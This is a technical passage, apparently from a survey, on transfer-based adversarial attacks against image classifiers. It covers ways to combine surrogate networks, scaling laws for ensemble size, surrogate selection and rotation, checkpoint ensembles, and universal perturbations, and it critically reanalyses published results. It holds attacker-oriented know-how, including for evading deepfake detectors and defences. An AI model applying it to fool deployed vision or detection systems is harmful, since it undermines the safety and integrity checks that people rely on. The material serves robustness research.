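Even when surrogates have gradients of equal length, those gradients can point in different directions. If the cosine between two such gradients is c, an l-2 step along their average raises each surrogate's loss by √((1 + c)/2) times as much as a step of the same length along that surrogate's own gradient. This fraction is 71% for c = 0, 50% for c = −0.5 and 22% for c = −0.9. At c = −1 the gradients cancel. A negative cosine between gradients is called gradient conflict.

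Nearly orthogonal gradients, which Liu and colleagues found between their ImageNet networks, are a milder problem than conflicting ones. A step along one surrogate's gradient leaves the other's loss unchanged to first order, so the two only have to share the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues suggested that one-step attacks on four networks did not always fool those networks because the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to each member's. But with four orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cosine between the average and each member is 1/√4, or 0.5. It would approach zero for some members only if another member's gradient were much larger or if the gradients conflicted.

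Disagreement between surrogates is more visible under an l-infinity constraint. Two unrelated gradients have opposite signs at about half of the pixel values, and at each of those the attacker can follow only one surrogate. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the signs of several networks' gradients for one photograph and found extremely low cosine similarities. They argued that an attack that ignores this variation overfits to the ensemble.

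### Reducing the variance between surrogates

Their remedy, SVRE, adapts a method for training models on random examples. Each outer step starts by computing the ensemble's gradient, g_ens, at the current image x. An inner loop then explores from a copy of the image, x̃. At each inner step it draws one surrogate t at random and computes

$$\tilde g = \nabla \ell_t(\tilde x) - \big(\nabla \ell_t(x) - g_{\text{ens}}\big)$$

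The term in brackets is the difference between this surrogate's gradient and the ensemble's gradient at the starting image. Subtracting it removes most of what is specific to that surrogate. The inner loop adds g̃ to a running total and moves x̃ in the direction of the total's sign. When the loop ends, the attacker discards x̃ and uses the total in the usual momentum update for the real image.

For a single pixel, suppose two surrogates have gradients of 3 and −1 at x, so the ensemble's gradient is 1. At x̃ the surrogates' gradients are 2.5 and −1.2. The corrected gradient is 2.5 − (3 − 1) = 0.5 if the first surrogate is drawn and −1.2 − (−1 − 1) = 0.8 if the second is drawn. Without the correction, the inner step would have used 2.5 or −1.2. The corrected values average 0.65, which is the true mean at x̃. The two averages match when g_ens is the mean of the surrogates' gradients, as it is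 when the losses are averaged. SVRE also allows averaging logits or probabilities, and the corrections may not cancel in those cases.

Xiong and colleagues set the number of inner steps to four times the number of surrogates. With four surrogates, each outer step requires computing at least 20 gradients, compared with four for a plain average. They reported that SVRE clearly outperformed averaging logits on unseen models. Some of that gain could come from sampling gradients at more points, since averaging over nearby points helps even with a single surrogate.

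### Changing the weights during the attack

Several methods change the weights during the attack. The simplest is EPGD, from *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Gazo and colleagues, 2019). At each step it uses only the surrogates that the current image does not yet fool, weighted equally, and it takes smaller steps as the target label becomes more probable. It won the targeted track of a competition at IJCAI 2019, where the score was the average perturbation size, with a penalty of 64 for each failure.

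Replacing PGD with EPGD improved the score from 41.00 to 39.82. Adding a third surrogate, with other refinements already in place, improved it from 38.62 to 34.98. The organisers used two of the networks they had given to participants for scoring, so the contest was largely white-box, and there was every reason to focus on the surrogates that the image had not yet fooled. The reason for doing so is weaker in transfer attacks, because a surrogate that the image has already fooled can still provide information about an unseen model.

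*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) introduced AdaEA. According to the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, AdaEA adapts the surrogates' weights and reduces the disparity between their gradients. They describe SMER as perturbing the image on each surrogate in random mini-batches and using reinforcement learning to set the weights.

### Looking for flat peaks that lie close together

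The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) targets the shape of the losses instead of the weights. Suppose surrogate t's loss has a peak of height h_t at the image x_t, with curvature κ_t in every direction. Near the peak,

$$\ell_t(x') \approx h_t - \frac{\kappa_t}{2}\,\|x'-x_t\|_2^2$$

The attack uses one image against all the surrogates, so the image usually sits some distance from each surrogate's peak. Flatter peaks make that distance matter less, just as they do when a single surrogate's peaks differ from the target's. With several surrogates, the attack can also shorten the distance by looking for peaks that are closer together. Wang and colleagues explain that CWA uses sharpness-aware minimisation, borrowed from model training, to find flatter peaks, and a "cosine similarity encourager" to bring them closer together.

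Simply attacking the surrogates in turn can encourage agreement between gradients. Let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives of two surrogates' losses. After a small step of size η along g₁, the second surrogate's gradient is about g₂ + ηH₂g₁. If the order is random, the extra terms average to

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2) = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The attack therefore drifts towards images where the two gradients have a larger inner product. SVRE's inner loop also draws one surrogate at a time, so it may benefit from the same effect.

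### Splitting consensus from difference

Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MIG-COW*, developed a method for attacking deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as real or fake. It uses integrated gradients, which average a surrogate's gradient along a straight path from a black image to the current one. It then combines the surrogates as follows:

1. Average the surrogates' integrated gradients to obtain a consensus direction.
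2. Form the matrix of inner products between every pair of gradients, and find its eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
3. Use the entries of this eigenvector as weights in a second combination of the gradients, and remove whatever part of the result is parallel to the consensus.
4. Add the two directions, with a weight of β on the consensus and 1 − β on the remainder, then apply momentum and a sign step.

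Seo and colleagues found that a β between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best. The remaining weight, 1 − β, is meant to preserve weaknesses specific to one architecture, which the consensus might average away.

The algebra for two surrogates casts some doubt on this. If their gradients have equal length and a positive cosine, the eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, so the remainder is the difference between the gradients. For β = 0.75, the final weights are about 0.55 on one surrogate and 0.20 on the other. But (−1, 1)/√2 is equally valid and reverses these weights. The algorithm has no rule for choosing between the two eigenvectors, so it can favour a surrogate regardless of which one still needs to be fooled. If the cosine is negative, the gradients conflict and the eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2. The resulting combination is parallel to the consensus, so the remainder disappears when correction is most needed.

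In a deepfake challenge with 1,403 fake images and a perturbation budget of 0.02, MIG-COW did not consistently transfer better than MI-FGSM with a plain average. With two convolutional surrogates, MIG-COW fooled the surrogates 99.96% of the time on average and two unseen detectors 7.16% of the time, compared with 91.00% and 6.26% for MI-FGSM. When Seo and colleagues added a vision transformer as a third surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the unseen detectors 7.59% of the time, compared with 5.60% for MIG-COW.

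MIG-COW also replaces the probability in the original integrated-gradient attack with a cross-entropy loss. With this loss but without the split, the attack fooled the two convolutional surrogates at least 99.9% of the time. Adding the split raised success on the transformer surrogate from 89.0% to 93.9%. Seo and colleagues ran this ablation only on surrogates, so it does not measure whether the split improves transfer to other models.

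### The repairs in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and CWA under the same conditions as a plain ensemble with equal weights. The surrogates were four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The published averages again include the surrogates, so the table below separates them from the nine unseen models:

| Attack | Published average | Four surrogates | Four unseen transformers | Five unseen defences | All nine unseen |
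|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.8% | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is "suboptimal" and that all four repairs outperform it. Their results support this only for AdaEA, and barely. AdaEA leads equal weighting by 0.4 points on unseen models, almost entirely because it fooled one defence, a denoiser called HGD, 66.3% of the time rather than 63.0%. It was slightly behind on the transformers. The published average makes SMER look worse than it should, because much of its deficit comes from the surrogates. SMER has the highest success rate on unseen transformers, by 0.9 points, but trails by more than that on the defences.

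CWA's result is harder to interpret. CWA fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, so ten steps or the benchmark's step size may not suit it. A longer run could show whether the problem is the method or its settings.

There may have been little to repair with these surrogates, because equal weights already fooled each of the four at least 99.4% of the time. Ravikumar and colleagues likewise found that correcting domination helped most at small budgets, and their advantage had mostly disappeared at about half the benchmark's budget of 0.063. Smaller budgets, targeted attacks or a mixture of standard and robust surrogates would test the repairs better. Under the benchmark's conditions, the number and choice of surrogates matter much more than how they are combined. On the same nine unseen models, MI-FGSM succeeds 27.7% of the time with ResNet-50 alone and 52.2% with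 all four networks at equal weight.

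## Choosing how many surrogate models to use, and which

Many trained image classifiers are free to download, so an attacker can easily collect dozens of surrogates instead of using only the benchmark's four. But each one adds a gradient computation to every step, and a network closely related to the others may improve transfer very little.

### From one surrogate to 64

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the Liu and colleagues who attacked Clarifai.com in 2016) increased the ensemble from one surrogate to 64. The 64 classifiers belong to 26 families, from the early convolutional network AlexNet to vision transformers, and the team drew the smaller ensembles from this pool at random. Their targeted attack used a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps to try to make classifiers label 100 photographs as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. They tested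 it on seven other networks, including Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt.

The success rate on each target rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of surrogates, T:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

C is the success rate with a single surrogate, since log 1 = 0, and α is proportional to the gain from each doubling of the number of surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that, for a given label, targets with the same architecture had the same α, while C varied with many details of the models and the attack.

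An invented case shows what such a law implies. Suppose that one surrogate succeeds 20% of the time and that each doubling adds seven percentage points:

| Surrogates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 27% | 34% | 41% | 48% | 55% | 62% | 69% |

The second surrogate raises the success rate by seven points, and the 64th raises it by about 0.16. Gaining another seven points after that takes 64 more models. Under the paper's formula, the number of models needed grows exponentially with the success rate, although the paper describes success as "converging exponentially".

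The line can't continue forever, because it would pass 100% at about 2,760 surrogates. Liu and colleagues ran into this limit in untargeted attacks, where they had to cut the budget to 2/255 to keep success from quickly reaching 100%. The true curve may be S-shaped, with a middle part that looks straight. This would be hard to detect in the data, because the fitted lines typically miss the measured rates by five to six points, nearly the gain from doubling the number of surrogates in the invented case. Some of that error is chance, since a rate near 50% measured on 100 photographs has a standard error of five points. Results for small ensembles also varied a good deal depending on which networks were drawn.

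Besides the number of surrogates, the attack's strength came from combining CWA with a transformation that alters the image's frequency content. For each surrogate, the attack averaged gradients over several altered copies of the image. In one comparison, adding this transformation raised the success rate for the label "car" from 44% to 65% on a Swin transformer. The transformation also adds a lot of computation, since with 20 copies per surrogate, which is typical for this method, 64 surrogates and 40 steps take 51,200 gradient computations per photograph.

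Larger ensembles also improved attacks on six defended targets, even though none of the surrogates had adversarial training. Liu and colleagues report improvements of more than 70% on the denoiser HGD, more than 30% on DiffPure and more than 20% on adversarially trained models. The paper's introduction gives only "over 10%" for defended models, which may be the smallest gain of the six. The two adversarially trained targets were trained on single-step attacks, so these gains are weak evidence about networks trained against PGD, although the paper concludes that scaling can break state-of-the-art adversarial training.

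### Why averaging over more models should help

Liu and colleagues also proved a theorem about how fast the attack should improve. For a targeted attack, let x\* be the allowed image with the lowest expected loss L over all models, and x̂ the one with the lowest average loss L̂ over T surrogates. If the surrogates are independent draws and x̂ approaches x\* as T grows, then

$$\sqrt{T}\,(\hat x - x^*) \to \mathcal N(0,\; H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}), \qquad T\,\big(L(\hat x)-L(x^*)\big) \to \tfrac12\|S\|_2^2, \quad S\sim\mathcal N(0,\; H^{-1/2}\Sigma H^{-1/2})$$

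H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at x\*, and Σ is the covariance of the surrogates' gradients there. (The printed theorem has exponents of +1/2 in the last expression, but the proof gives −1/2.) The distance from the ideal image thus shrinks like 1/√T, and the excess loss like 1/T.

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. Expanding the gradient of L̂ around x\* gives

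$$0 = \nabla \hat L(\hat x) \approx \nabla \hat L(x^*) + H(\hat x - x^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat x - x^* \approx -H^{-1}\,\nabla \hat L(x^*)$$

The gradient on the right is an average of T random gradients whose expected value is zero, so its typical size is proportional to 1/√T. Near a minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so a distance proportional to 1/√T adds a loss proportional to 1/T.

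This argument holds for any average of random losses, not just those of neural networks. In a one-pixel example, surrogate t has the loss ½(x − a_t)², where the a_t are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². The expected loss is lowest at x = 0, but the attacker picks the mean of the a_t over T surrogates, which has variance σ²/T. The expected excess loss is therefore σ²/(2T). Going from 4 surrogates to 16 halves the typical distance from 0 and cuts the expected excess loss to a quarter.

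Real surrogates are not independent draws. If any two of the a_t have correlation ρ, the variance formula for copies of one image applies, and the excess loss becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{T}\Big)$$

The excess loss never falls below ρσ²/2, however many surrogates the attacker adds. Of the 64 networks in the scaling study, 31 come from five families (eight RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets, five ResNets and five ViTs), and nearly all were trained on the same 1,000-class ImageNet data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the theorem as a sign of convergence without deriving the measured rates from it. Under the theorem's 1/T law, each doubling of the number of surrogates halves the remaining excess loss, so the gains shrink, whereas under the measured logarithmic trend each doubling raises attack success by the same amount.

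The proof also requires the best image to lie strictly inside the perturbation budget, where the gradient can be zero. In practice, many pixels end at the edge. Suppose the pixel in the example can move only between −1 and 1, and every surrogate's loss is lowest somewhere between 2 and 4. A single surrogate then gives the right answer, 1, and adding more changes nothing.

For a pixel at the edge of its allowed range, the attacker only needs the sign of the average gradient. Suppose a pixel's gradient is normally distributed and independent across surrogates, with a mean equal to a quarter of its standard deviation. The average then has the wrong sign 40% of the time with one surrogate, 31% with four, 16% with 16 and 2% with 64. As the number of surrogates T grows, the probability of a wrong sign eventually falls much faster than 1/√T.

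For cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues simplify the excess loss to about D/(2T), where D is the number of input values and T is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates, the formula gives 1,176. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 labels has a loss of 6.9, so 64 surrogates are far too few for the formula to apply.

The simplification also assumes that Σ equals H. Statisticians rely on this identity when they fit a model's parameters to data drawn from that model. In an attack, pixel values replace the parameters and networks replace the data, and the identity can fail. For example, if all the surrogates were the same network, their gradients would not vary, so Σ would be zero, but H could still be positive.

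### A bound that allows for related surrogates

Yao and colleagues avoid the independence assumption in a further bound on the transferability error, the expected loss an attacker gives up by optimising on surrogates. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\le\; 4R_T + \sqrt{\frac{18\,\gamma\,\beta^2}{T}\,\ln\frac{2^{\,2+1/\gamma}\,K^{1/q}}{\delta}}$$

Here β is the largest possible loss, q is any constant above 1, and γ = q/(q − 1).

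R_T measures the complexity of the surrogates. Suppose we toss a coin for each surrogate, then look for an input with a high loss on the surrogates that came up heads and a low loss on the others. If such an input exists for most outcomes of the tosses, the surrogates are so flexible that a high average loss on them could be due to chance. For simple feed-forward networks, Yao and colleagues prove that R_T is at most proportional to the size of the weights divided by √T.

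K measures how far the surrogates' joint distribution departs from independent draws. It equals 1 when the surrogates are independent and grows as they become more dependent. If ln K grows in proportion to T, the second term stops shrinking as T increases, much as correlation sets a floor in the one-pixel example.

The bound supports using more surrogates, making them less dependent, and preferring simpler ones if the attack overfits, but it is too loose to determine how many to use. Even with independent surrogates, the most favourable q and 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds β when T is below 92. Since the error can't exceed β anyway, the bound guarantees nothing for ensembles this small.

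Yao and colleagues also split the expected loss into two parts. For the squared loss, with f̄ the mean output over all models,

$$L_P(x') = \underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

They infer that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. But diversity here means disagreement about the finished adversarial example, which does not always help the attacker. For example, if the correct output is 1 and any positive output counts as correct, two models that both output −1 are both wrong, with an average squared loss of 4. Outputs of −2.5 and 0.5 have the same mean and a higher average loss, 6.25, but the second model is still right.

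They trained 54 small networks on each of three image sets, combining six architectures with three transformations of the training data and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. A ResNet-18 was the target. The variance term was small, about a tenth of the loss during 20-step attacks. Success rose consistently as they enlarged the ensemble to as many as 18 networks, even on CIFAR-10, where the variance was about a hundredth of the loss and sometimes fell.

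That last experiment changed both the number of surrogates and their similarity to the convolutional target, because Yao and colleagues added fully connected networks first and convolutional ones afterwards. Their advice to use simple surrogates also has limits. In slides for the conference talk, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that transfer first rose and then fell as they loosened a cap on the size of the surrogates' weights, so very simple surrogates are also a poor choice.

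### Whether the gradients of many surrogates cancel

Both theories assume that the attacker finds the best image for the surrogates, which may become harder as their number grows. Liu and colleagues saw the straight-line growth only with attacks that reduce disagreement between surrogates, such as SVRE and CWA. Plain MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates, but more slowly. In tests with ensembles of one to 30 networks, its average gradient after ten steps shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew, while CWA's did not. They attribute this to gradient conflict and conclude that the optimisation eventually stalls.

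A small average gradient doesn't necessarily stall MI-FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign and so still moves every pixel by a full step. It also doesn't prove that the models' gradients conflict, since the average of 30 equally long gradients at right angles to one another is only 18% as long as each of them. As more models are added, the average can shrink while aligning better with the component the gradients share, just as momentum's sum over steps can recover a small shared component. For example, if 64 equally long gradients have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.03, their average is only 21% as long as each of them, but its cosine similarity with the shared component is 0.82.

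A fall all the way to zero suggests a further cause. Some surrogates' gradients may point in opposite directions, or the attack may have already succeeded on some surrogates, leaving them confident of the chosen label and their cross-entropy gradients tiny.

Plain averaging can benefit from many surrogates in an easier setting. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran untargeted MI-FGSM with averaged logits, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. With 20 surrogates, the attack fooled eight unseen targets 93.2% of the time on average, compared with 72.6% with four. They also found that different classifiers' gradients were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of about 0.006. Cancellation may therefore be a problem mainly for targeted attacks or small budgets, both of which the scaling study used.

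### Rotating the surrogates between steps

An attacker with 20 surrogates doesn't need to use all of them at every step. Yang and colleagues draw a few at random for each step and average those models' logits as usual. Momentum then averages over more of the surrogates, because its running total adds up gradients from steps that used different networks.

They first tried this with four surrogates. The success rates are averages over eight unseen targets, and the times are for 1,000 photographs:

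| Surrogates at each step | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 45.2% | 5.4 minutes |
| Three, drawn at random from the four | 45.2% | 4.6 minutes |
| Two, drawn at random from the four | 44.4% | 3.1 minutes |
| The same three throughout | 40.6% | 4.5 minutes |

Using two networks at a time lost 0.8 points but took 43% less time. Leaving one network out altogether lost 4.6 points and saved much less time. The number of different networks used over the whole attack therefore mattered more than the number used at once.

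The pattern doesn't hold for every base attack. With ghost networks, which randomly switch off parts of each surrogate, two rotating surrogates reached 45.2% and three fixed ones reached 47.7%. With variance tuning, the two options were nearly equal (60.4% and 60.3%), though the rotating version was still faster.

Rotating surrogates helped more with the larger pool of 20. Drawing a new random set of four at each step succeeded 88.4% of the time, closing about three quarters of the gap between four fixed surrogates (72.6%) and all 20 (93.2%). Ten such draws include about 18 of the 20 networks on average. Repeated draws of the same network matter more with only two per step. Yang and colleagues raised success from 83.5% to 85.5% by drawing without replacement, so that each network was used exactly once.

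They also compared rotation with cleverer ways of combining four fixed surrogates:

| Attack, with four surrogates per step | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 minutes |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 minutes |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 minutes |
| SMER | 80.4% | 92.9 minutes |
| Plain averaging, rotating through 20 | 88.4% | 5.9 minutes |

The rotating attack had access to five times as many networks, so the comparison is unequal. It is still realistic for ImageNet, where extra surrogates only need to be downloaded. The main overhead is memory, with the 20 loaded networks taking up about a fifth of a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

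Each additional surrogate eventually helps less, even when it requires almost no extra computation. Yang and colleagues enlarged the pool from four models to 40 while still using four per step, and attack success rose quickly up to 20 models and slowly after that.

### Similar and dissimilar surrogates

If surrogates share their errors, four from different families should beat four from the same one. Yang and colleagues tested this with MI-FGSM and no rotation:

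| Four surrogates | Average success on eight targets |
|---|---|
| VGGs | 65.6% |
| Dual path networks | 73.0% |
| ResNets | 73.3% |
| DenseNets | 76.5% |
| One from each family | 78.5% |

The mixed set did best, but it beat the DenseNets by only two points. The targets included a VGG and a DenseNet, but leaving them out hardly changes that lead. The choice of family mattered more, since the DenseNets beat the VGGs by 11 points. Adding a fourth network from the same family still gained 3.6 to 5.2 points, about as much as the 5.3 gained by adding a fourth to the mixed set.

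All four families are convolutional. Crossing over to transformers had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues started with three convolutional surrogates (a ResNet-101, a DenseNet-161 and a VGG-11), added one more to the pool and rotated through it:

| Fourth surrogate | MobileNet-v2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B (transformer) | PiT-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.7% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
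| ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 97.5% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.9% | 97.3% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 97.1% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| CaiT-S (transformer) | 96.8% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Adding another convolutional network to the ensemble raised success on DeiT-B by five to eight points, while adding a transformer raised it by 26 to 35. At the hypothetical rate of seven points per doubling of the number of surrogates, a gain of 35 points would take five doublings, from three surrogates to 96. Adding a transformer barely reduced success on the convolutional targets. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture should therefore include both kinds of surrogate before adding more of either.

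Measuring the cosine similarity of two networks' gradients is a more direct way to judge whether they make the same errors than comparing their architectures, which are only a rough guide. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the least similar pair in a pool of object detectors, then keep adding the detector whose highest similarity to any already chosen is lowest. Two detectors with nearly the same design made far worse surrogates than two dissimilar ones. Attack success rose as they went from two surrogates to four, but a fifth added little because its gradients resembled those already covered. They were designing camouflage for vehicles, so their results may not carry over to small changes in photographs.

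Choosing the least similar networks can make it harder to fool all the surrogates at once, because their gradients may strongly oppose each other. If most pairs of ImageNet classifiers have similarities close to the 0.006 that Yang and colleagues measured, the differences between pairs may also be too small to rank them reliably.

### Making many surrogates from one network

For a specialised task, such as reading medical scans, there may be few public networks to download, and training several from scratch is expensive. Several methods therefore make many surrogates out of one:

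- Ghost networks switch off random parts of a trained network at each step. Adding them to four surrogates raised Yang and colleagues' average from 45.2% to 53.3%, for a third more computing time.
- LGV (large geometric vicinity) continues training a finished network at a high learning rate and saves variants along the way.
- Bayesian sampling draws several plausible sets of weights for one architecture, where ordinary training keeps a single set.

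Ordinary training also passes through many versions of a network, and Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, use those. Their argument is that a network first learns patterns that any good classifier needs, then increasingly memorises details of its own training images. They discard the earliest checkpoints, whose validation accuracy is less than 60% of the final value. They weight the others by the gap between training and validation accuracy, a sign of memorisation:

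$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k\,\text{gap}_t}}{\sum_s e^{-k\,\text{gap}_s}}$$

One method keeps the checkpoints with the largest weights, enough to make up 98% of the total weight, which leaves about 40 from 100 epochs of training. Adding the rest, which had overfitted most, made the attack worse. Fully trained networks, which most attackers use, are therefore not necessarily the best surrogates.

These are their results on ImageNet for ten steps without momentum, at a budget of 16/255:

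| Surrogates | Four convolutional targets | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and two small transformers | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| 40 LGV variants of a ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| Checkpoints of a ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints of a small transformer (ViT-Tiny) | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Checkpoints of both | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Checkpoints of one small convolutional network worked very well as surrogates for other convolutional networks but poorly for transformers, as expected if combining checkpoints averages out random variation from training but not the errors common to their architecture. Adding checkpoints of a transformer nearly doubled attack success on transformers, but LGV did not improve with the same combination.

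The checkpoints' large lead over the four-network ensemble comes partly from the number of surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoints succeeded 99.9% of the time and four finished networks 91.7%. When Li and colleagues used 40 finished networks instead, ten of each architecture, success rose to 98.2%, closing most of the gap. They did not run this comparison on ImageNet, where it would have been more informative because success rates were further from 100%. When they used only four random checkpoints per step on ImageNet, success fell to 82.1% on convolutional targets and 26.8% on transformers. Momentum also raised success on transformers, from 33.3% to 53.2% with the full set of ResNet-18 checkpoints.

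Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea for transformers in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*. They make three randomised variants of each surrogate. One drops some attention heads (the parallel units that relate parts of the image to one another), another rescales the attention scores at random, and the third mixes features within a layer. To decide how much randomness to use, they attack each variant and test the resulting adversarial examples on the other original surrogates, which stand in for unknown targets. An automatic search then picks the settings that transfer best.

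With four surrogates, the variants raised average success from 70.5% to 93.4% on unseen transformers and from 48.1% to 78.8% on mostly convolutional targets. They also used six times as much computation during the attack and required a one-off search that used nearly three times as much as the attack itself.

Some of the improvement did not require the variants. The original ensemble fooled two of its own four surrogates less than 80% of the time, so ten steps of the usual size were not enough. Tripling the step size alone raised the averages to 87.1% and 65.5%. Cao and colleagues also found that SVRE and SMER clearly beat equal weights with these surrogates. The two methods made almost no difference in the 2026 benchmark, where equal weights already fooled every surrogate. An attacker should therefore check success on the surrogates before collecting more of them.

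## Making one perturbation work on many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to any photograph, so the pattern that changes the label of the anemone fish should also change the labels of fire engines and table lamps. To compute it, the attacker averages gradients over images, and has to choose how many images to use in total and how many at each step.

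### From single images to mini-batches

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined the goal with two conditions. If k(x) is the label that a network gives to image x, the perturbation δ must satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\big) \ge 1-\eta$$

The probability is over natural images, and η is the share of images that the attacker is willing to miss. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes.

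Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, it finds the smallest addition that changes the label, adds it and projects the total back onto the ball. It stops once the perturbation fools a chosen share of the training images. With 10,000 training images, ten for each ImageNet class, and a budget of 10/255, it fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. Shuffling the training images produced quite different perturbations that worked about equally well.

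The PGD version came from Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*. At each step it draws a mini-batch B, a small random subset of the training images, and averages their gradients:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_k),y_i\big), \qquad \delta_{k+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

Here Π clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. The attacker repeats this for several passes over the training images. On VGG-16, with the same 5,000 images and ten passes for both methods, PGD lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 22.5% in 16 minutes. The older algorithm lowered it to 36.0% in 101 minutes.

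Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack could raise the average loss by making one image's loss very large. Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped each image's loss at 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001 for the correct label. An image above the cap has a gradient of zero and no longer affects the step. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, used log(1 + ℓ) instead, which divides each image's gradient by 1 + ℓ, so an image with a loss of 9 has its gradient reduced to a tenth. When losses are averaged over surrogate models, one model's loss can dominate in the same way.

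### Batches of separate attacks

Researchers also put images into batches when they want a separate perturbation for each one, simply because a graphics card processes many images at once. The batch size should then make no difference. The gradient of the average loss over N images, taken with respect to image i, is

$$\nabla_{x_i}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{x_i}\ell_i$$

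This is the gradient the image would have on its own, divided by N. Dividing by N doesn't change a sign step, or an l-2 step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length.

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four ImageNet networks in batches of one to 128. Larger batches weakened every attack, especially those with an l-2 limit. Success fell most for l-2 PGD on Inception-v3, from 94.54% on single images to 85.47% in batches of 128. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the drop.

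Redgrave and Crum attribute the problem to vanishing gradients. Rounding alone seems an unlikely cause, because all their batch sizes were powers of two, and dividing by a power of two loses no precision unless the number is already close to the smallest the computer can store. Another possibility is the small constant that many programs add to the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradient is shorter than that constant, averaging shrinks the l-2 step roughly in proportion to the batch size. This would explain why l-2 attacks suffered more, but Redgrave and Crum did not test it. Whatever the cause, averaging the losses may make a model look more robust than it is, and summing them instead takes no extra computation.

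### How many training images

Published results differ widely on how many images an attacker needs to make a universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of new photographs with a perturbation made from 500 images, fewer than one per class, and on 78.9% with 10,000. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives about 2,000 as the number needed for a 50% fooling rate. Shafahi and colleagues found that the attack on Inception-v3 improved sharply once the images outnumbered the 1,000 classes. But Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, found that the number of images hardly mattered on ResNet-50, even down to 100.

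The budget doesn't explain the disagreement, because all four experiments used 10/255. The network explains some of it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, ran mini-batch PGD on five networks and measured the fooling rate on new photographs:

| Network attacked | 500 training images | 10,000 training images |
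|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| VGG-16 | 81.7% | 93.5% |
| VGG-19 | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 41.7% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 23.4% | 90.8% |

Five hundred images appear to be plenty for AlexNet but nearly useless for ResNet-152, so testing only one of these networks would be misleading.

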